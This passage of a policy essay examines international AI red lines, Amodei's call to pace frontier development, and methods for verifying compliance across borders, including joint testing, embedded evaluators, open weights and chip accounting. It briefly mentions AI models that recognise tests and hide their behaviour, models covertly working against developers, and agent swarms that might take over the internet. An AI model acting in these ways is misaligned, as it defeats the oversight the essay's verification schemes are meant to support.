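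The Beijing wording covers this route better because it includes the creation of new systems. It allows such work if a person explicitly approves and assists, but a tired manager who approves a 2,000-page plan written by agents would technically meet that condition. The experts in London expected governments and companies to claim that superficial oversight was enough, particularly if they believed they were in a race. A useful red line would have to specify what a reviewer must understand and be able to stop, and none of the seven documents does this in a form that an outsider could apply.

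Of the four candidate red lines, this is the least ready for an agreement. Leading developers have the most reason to want this ability, since it could improve all the others. The London experts thought a universal limit on it would require coordination between the United States and China, which they expected to be difficult to secure.

### Objections to an agreement

Chinese guidance is not binding and most Western company policies are voluntary, so the overlap between them does not commit anyone. That need not prevent a shared red line, because governments would agree to it as a new promise and each country would then turn it into domestic rules. China could move quickly, perhaps by adding tests to the registration process it already uses for chatbots.

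The objection is stronger where China has chosen not to regulate. In an article in *Science*, Chinese legal and industry experts, including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explained that the country's rules exempt AI research and the open-source release of models. Those exemptions cover much of the work in which self-replication or automated research might first appear. The experts suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of the extreme risks from misuse.

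Another obstacle is the US government's opposition to international control. At the Security Council in September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. A year later, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his September 2026 summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and called the US Department of Justice "our guardrail".

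Supporters of red lines can reply that the same administration has proposed a protocol on terrorism and an incident channel with China. It seems willing to make narrow bilateral deals but not to give authority to an international body. That leaves room for a red line but removes much of the enforcement the scientists wanted. The Beijing statement relies on an international audit, and the organisers of the Global Call suggest a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

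China prefers a wider forum. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The two governments might therefore accept the same limit but disagree about which forum to use for the agreement.

The hardest objection to shared red lines is that each side suspects the other of using safety to hold it back. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Americans who favour strict export controls fear that China would use a joint slowdown to catch up. In an essay about American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

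Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere could work out together which abilities to test and what evidence a developer should provide, without exposing model weights or trade secrets. Dong concedes that where to place a red line would remain a political choice. Red lines that burden China and the United States about equally would be easier to defend against accusations of bad faith, so a ban on unauthorised copying is a better start than a restriction on open weights.

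### Amodei's call for worldwide pacing

In September 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to make its models more capable at a slower rate, so that work on preventing risks had time to catch up. He predicted that without a slowdown, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. He also wrote that worldwide pacing would require China's cooperation.

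In the same essay, he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

Combining the two requests makes some sense because a country with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken. A stronger American position could therefore make American restraint more likely. But China would have little reason to join the plan. If both countries slowed equally, China would stay behind, and the chip controls could widen the gap.

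China's foreign ministry responded two days after the essay appeared. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The state-run *Global Times* dismissed the essay in an editorial. Trump was no more receptive, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead of China.

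Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies because it sees AI as central to its sovereignty. But The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that the researcher Gabriel Wagner saw more common ground between Amodei and the Chinese government than people might assume. On the day of the foreign ministry's reply, TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which covers several of the same risks. Beijing shares many of Amodei's worries but objects to his terms for dealing with them.

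Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had begun to slow down on its own in November, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is roughly right, pacing needs many more developers to take part, including Chinese ones.

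Narrow red lines do not depend on settling this dispute. A rule against unauthorised copying, for example, would not require either country to train models more slowly or change its policy on chips.

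## Whether compliance could be verified across borders

Verification means checking, by means another party can trust, that someone is keeping to a red line or other commitment. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states may refuse to limit their own advanced AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, because acting alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage.

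"Compliance" covers at least five separate claims, and some are far harder to prove than others.

| Claim | Evidence | Who needs access | What the check could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has a safety policy | The published text and its dated versions | Anyone | Almost nothing |
| It ran the tests it promised | Time-stamped logs, transcripts, records of computing time, staff interviews | An assessor or regulator who can read the company's records | Test questions, abilities of unreleased models |
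| The results are true | A repeat of the tests on the same version of the model | A tester who can use the model without its safeguards | Dangerous abilities, the tester's own methods |
| The safeguards work | Attempts to break them, records of alerts and responses | A tester with permission to attack the live system | Weak points, users' data |
| Nobody trained an undeclared model | Chip inventories, electricity records, logs from every large data centre | Inspectors who can visit all of a country's large sites | Chip numbers, training methods, military work |

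Anyone can check the first claim online, as METR did when it found that the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had published no framework. The last is the hardest to check, because inspectors have to show that something did not happen anywhere in a country. A company can also satisfy one claim and fail the next. It might publish a good policy but skip the tests, or report accurate results for a model whose safeguards are easy to bypass.

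### Exchanging tests and using a neutral tester

The least intrusive way to check results is for two countries to exchange tests. Officials first agree on the danger and the kind of attacker to test for. Each country's institute then writes tasks, with instructions on tools, time and the number of attempts. The institutes share some tasks and withhold the rest, so that developers cannot train their models on the whole set. Both then run the shared tasks on the same open-weight model. If their scores match, they are probably running the test in the same way, and each can then test its own country's models and report the results.

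Some exchange of testing tools already happens informally. Z.ai and the US government's testers both report scores on ExploitBench, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has used British testing software. But such an exchange cannot show either side that the other reported its results honestly, and it would leave out the classified cyber benchmarks that the US government is developing.

Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal tests that outsiders cannot see, so nobody else can confirm whether a model has crossed a threshold. They argue that a shared measurement procedure would make independent audits possible now, even though no international body yet has the power to enforce the results.

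A developer can tie a test result to a specific model with a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from the file of weights. Changing even one weight produces a different hash. If the developer publishes the hash on the day of the test, an inspector can later hash the model in use and check whether the two match. This needs no new hardware, but the inspector has to be sure that the file on the inspected machine is the one serving customers.

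Testing in a third country would reduce some of the distrust. The two governments would choose a country whose institute they both accept, perhaps Singapore. Their engineers would inspect the computers there before any model arrived. The developer would deliver encrypted weights, the local testers would run the agreed tasks, and both governments would receive only the score, the number of attempts and whether the model exceeded the limit. The staff would then wipe the machines while both sides watched.

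Testing a model is possible with today's equipment, and institutes from several countries have already run joint tests. Delivering the weights is harder, because they are a company's most valuable secret and the host country's intelligence service might be tempted to copy them. The developer could keep the weights in its own country and let the testers connect remotely, but then the testers could not be sure which model they were testing.

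### When two honest testers disagree

Two institutes can reach opposite verdicts by chance, even if neither cheats. Suppose an agreement bans the release of any model that succeeds at 25% or more of a certain type of cyberattack task. An American and a Chinese institute each test the same model on 50 of these tasks. The American testers see 10 successes (20%) and the Chinese testers see 17 (34%). The model could be released under the American result but not under the Chinese one.

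The standard error shows how far a result typically moves by luck alone. For the difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, each measured on n tasks, it is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

SE = √[(0.20 × 0.80)/50 + (0.34 × 0.66)/50] ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 points

The 14-point gap is therefore about 1.6 standard errors, and statisticians usually want about two before they rule out chance. If the model's true success rate were the same in both laboratories, a gap at least this large would appear about 11% of the time. Each result is also too imprecise to show whether the model is above or below the 25% limit. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 33% for the American result and about 22% to 48% for the Chinese result.

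Larger samples would not necessarily make the institutes' results agree. If each ran 500 tasks and they still found 20% and 34%, the standard error of the difference would fall to 2.8 points, and the 14-point gap would be five standard errors wide. That is too large to attribute to luck, so the institutes would know they were measuring different things, perhaps because one had given the model better tools or more time.

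A common protocol removes that kind of difference by fixing the tasks, tools, token budget, number of attempts and scoring. Suppose both institutes follow one, and the model's true success rate under it is 27%. They can still land on opposite sides of the limit:

| Tasks run by each institute | Chance of opposite verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50 | 47% |
| 500 | 25% |
| 2,000 | 4% |

With 50 tasks each, whether the institutes agree might be almost a matter of chance. The problem is worst for models close to the limit, which are also the ones governments are most likely to argue about. Writing 2,000 realistic attack tasks would take a lot of work, and running the same 50 tasks 40 times is not a substitute. It would measure the model's skill at those tasks very precisely but add little information about its skill at similar ones.

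The institutes in the example could reach the same verdict more cheaply, with the original 50 tasks each, by agreeing in advance on what to do with an uncertain result. Both would block the model under a strict rule that blocks a release if any part of the 95% range is above 25%, and both would allow it under a lenient rule that blocks a release only if the whole range is above 25%. The choice between the rules is political, but it changes developers' incentives. The strict rule gives a developer with a safe model a reason to pay for a larger test, which would narrow the range, while the lenient rule gives a developer with a dangerous model a reason to keep the test small.

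### Outside assessors at Anthropic

Even accurate tests on a finished model cannot show what happened during its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face break-in, which arose well before any final version existed, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alert. And a model that recognises a test may hide how it would otherwise behave. Apollo Research proposes placing outside assessors inside the company with the same access as employees.

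METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early version of outside verification. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw text in which the models reason before answering. METR used this access to assess the risk from agents the companies were running internally.

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and gave a reason that applies to verification generally. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public, but some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets about computing power and training, so assessors would see that information and publish their reasoning and conclusions.

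Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace. Their access to internal tools is almost the same as that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

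The first results came three weeks later, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had published its report on the risks from automated AI research in August, and METR read a private version along with a large amount of unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

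Outsiders saw private information, reached a less reassuring conclusion than the company had, and published it, which is good evidence that the arrangement can work. Few of the checks that governments might write into a treaty have been tried in practice.

The same episode also shows the main weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

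Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. An American regulator might accept that, especially if it could ask to see the redacted material. A Chinese official would be relying on an American nonprofit's assurance about an American company, without seeing most of the best evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies most strongly to readers in a rival country, so a foreign inspector would probably see less than METR's readers did.

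### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Their tasks differ, and so does what they may publish.

| Assessor | Task | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
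| Goodfire | Studying models' internal workings to monitor and debug training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; nothing published about internal-only models |

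Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest set of terms. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the staff in advance and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or declined.

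Transluce controls the wording of its report, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about internal-only models, which seriously limits verification because unreleased models are the hardest for a foreign government to learn about by other means. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive an unredacted version. Two governments could copy this arrangement by sending the unredacted version to a small inspectorate they both trusted.

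*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms for handling what employees tell an assessor in conversation. Apollo Research may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over what a worried employee can make public. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

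Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain its own limits essential to the deal. The right matters even more across borders, because it lets a reader who cannot see the evidence at least learn how much is missing and who removed it.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of the pledge OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce's announcement describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee, which supports his argument. OpenAI instead presents the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

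All of these assessors work for organisations in the United States or Britain, and neither government would readily let a rival's experts work inside its leading laboratory. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a design that countries could share more easily than assessors. The developer makes specific safety claims and the assessors try to verify or disprove each one, much as financial auditors do. American and Chinese assessors could each work at home from the same list of claims, with the same standard of evidence, and exchange their findings but not the underlying data. Each side would still have to believe that the other's assessors were independent, which would be hard to establish for a state-backed Chinese institute or for an American group that depends on companies for access.

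### Whether Chinese laboratories have similar assessors

It is unclear whether any Chinese laboratory has a comparable arrangement. CAICT has tested models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, security partners tried out Z.ai's GLM-5.3 before its general release, and Concordia AI wrote a risk framework with Z.ai. From what these outside organisations have published, none of this work gave outsiders both access to training records and a right to publish unwelcome findings. A laboratory could have granted such access privately, and Chinese regulators may see more than the public does.

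A regulator's access may be an effective check at home, but it is not a full substitute for cross-border verification, because a foreign government would want to know what the regulator asked and whether it had any reason to protect the company. China would have the same questions about the American agencies that test models before release.

Chinese laboratories could offer something comparable without giving Americans access. A developer might host assessors from a Chinese university and let them publish the terms they worked under, including what they asked to see and what the company refused. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for this kind of work, has published one for describing an assessor's working conditions, and Transluce will use it for its OpenAI report. If Chinese assessors used the same standard, outsiders could compare the arrangements even where they could not see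 the evidence.

### Open weights are easier to test and harder to control

Many Chinese developers publish their weights, which solves some of these problems but creates others. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testers need neither the developer's permission nor a trip to a neutral country. They can compare hashes to confirm that they all have the same file. They can also switch off the model's refusals, retrain it and run it for as long as they like, and anyone who doubts the results can repeat the test later. This access let the British and American institutes test DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 thoroughly. Their first tests of Kimi K3 were limited because Moonshot hosted the model.

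The published file contains no record of how the developer trained the model, what earlier versions did or whether staff are using a stronger model internally. Testers of an open model can check whether its reported results are true, but they learn little about undeclared models.

If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an inspector can check how it is used by reading the logs. Once the weights are published, there are no central logs, so nobody could verify a promise that "no terrorist will use this model". Governments can check only what the developer did before publication, such as testing a maliciously retrained copy or waiting for defenders to fix certain flaws.

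American testers can already examine the best Chinese open models, but Chinese testers cannot examine American closed models with the safeguards removed. A deal that gave both sides equal testing rights would therefore give China more new information than it gave the United States. Washington might reasonably ask for something in return, such as access to the models that Chinese companies keep private or a say in when developers publish weights.

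### Accounting for chips and training

None of these methods would reveal a model that a developer had trained in secret. For that, inspectors could start from the fact that training a leading model takes a large number of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and which only a few companies can make. They would proceed roughly like this:

1. Each country declares its advanced AI chips and the data centres that hold them.
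2. Inspectors compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales and with customs records.
3. They visit sites, count chips and check electricity use. Satellite images help them look for sites that nobody declared.
4. Operators account for how the chips spent their time, including every large training run.
5. Inspectors investigate any gap between what the chips could have done and what the operators reported.

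Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that training uses 40% of that speed in practice. In a day the site can do:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would occupy the whole site for about 29 days. That is 8% of the site's annual capacity, so inspectors whose accounts were accurate to within 5% should notice it. But Kimi K2's training took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The site could repeat it in less than a day, using about 0.24% of its annual capacity, and inspectors couldn't distinguish that from repairs and idle time. Chip accounting could therefore expose a very large undeclared run, but it would probably miss a smaller one. It would also miss a group that downloaded an open model and trained it a little further.

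Inspectors could make training records harder to falsify by spot-checking the training itself. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at regular points during training. An inspector could pick two consecutive checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them with the recorded data, and check whether the result closely matches the later checkpoint. A developer who had invented the records would struggle to pass. But the inspector would need access to the weights, data and training code, which together are almost everything a company wants to keep secret.

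Engineers hope that better hardware will reduce that exposure. A chip could keep a signed record of how much work it had done, or a sealed device attached to it could confirm that a run matched what was declared without revealing the data. Some recent AI chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running, but their makers designed this feature mainly to protect customers from other users and cloud companies. To verify a treaty, the feature would have to withstand a government that owns the chips, can open them and has years to look for weaknesses.

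Governments may not have to wait for such chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but that countries can often make up for this by giving up some secrecy and allowing greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres. They see this as grounds for hope if there is enough political will. Lack of political will is also the main obstacle, because the countries that most need verification are the least willing to let each other's inspectors in.

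*Verifying International Agreements on AI* combines several methods in six layers. These layers can consist of devices or people, including inspectors and whistleblowers. For example, a hidden data centre might escape a count of declared chips, but one of its engineers could still report it. The report, based on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, finds that researchers have explored many mechanisms but have not made clear how to combine them without creating new weaknesses. They have also examined few of the practical questions in detail.

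US export controls would give China a reason to underreport its chips. Washington restricts sales of its most advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but smugglers have brought some into China. An honest Chinese declaration would include those chips and could help American investigators trace the sellers. If China left them out, its declaration would be false from the start. The United States could promise not to use the declarations for enforcement, but American supporters of the controls would see that as rewarding smugglers.

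### What the World Internet Conference study found

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, the broadest recent survey of what governments have in place. Two Chinese academics and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the work. Contributors came from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, the British Standards Institution and the French nonprofit SaferAI, but none came from the leading American developers.

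The researchers assessed 24 countries, including China, the United States and the United Kingdom, using public information up to 31 August 2026. They answered 130 detailed yes-or-no questions and used the answers to place each country in one of five tiers on 22 indicators. They describe a country in the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Share of countries in the top two tiers |
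|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and continuing compliance reviews | More than 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Mutual recognition of certificates and enforcement across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
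| Limiting risks and controlling deployment | About a fifth |

Countries were much better at writing standards than at checking or enforcing them. Controlling deployment and reporting incidents were among their weakest areas, and most lacked stable ways to share risk information across borders. Some of the gaps may reflect secrecy, because the researchers counted an arrangement only if they could find public evidence of it. They gave no country an overall score or rank.

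The figure of more than 40% for independent verification comes from questions about whether a country requires assessments before deployment, runs certification programmes and supervises systems in use. A country could do well on all of these without letting any foreigner check the results, so the figure is weak evidence that compliance could be verified across borders. None of the 130 questions covers counting chips or training compute, so the study doesn't show whether governments could detect an undeclared model.

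The World Internet Conference's proposals are more useful for cross-border work. They divide verification into three levels. The first is a review of safety commitments and compliance records, which would help check whether a policy exists and whether the developer ran its tests. The second is testing how models and systems behave, which would help check whether results are true and how strong the safeguards are. The third is technical verification, including hardware that can confirm what it is running and audits that protect private data. The conference suggests only that governments "explore" this third level.

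Countries would begin with joint evaluations and exchanges on method, using an agreed protocol for classifying risks, setting test conditions and presenting results. They would develop benchmarks together and jointly attack models under controlled conditions. They would consider accepting each other's verdicts only later. This order is right because two honest institutes can easily disagree. The researchers similarly warn that one model may receive different verdicts under different benchmarks and attack tests.

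The study also calls for a standard record of each check, listing the commitment, who assessed it, what they tested, the risks they found, the risk remaining after safeguards and the date of the next review. Assessors would test a model again after a major update or repair. The same format could be used for METR's findings at Anthropic or a Chinese institute's findings at Alibaba, so a foreign reader could quickly see what had not been examined.

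The proposals commit no one, since the researchers state that they do not speak for any country or institution. But their group includes the industry ministry's think tank and several major Chinese developers, and the researchers accept that a company's own statements are not enough to show outsiders that its safeguards are in place. A Chinese and a Western institute could jointly test one open-weight model, using a published protocol and at least several hundred tasks, without a treaty, new hardware or access to anyone's secrets.
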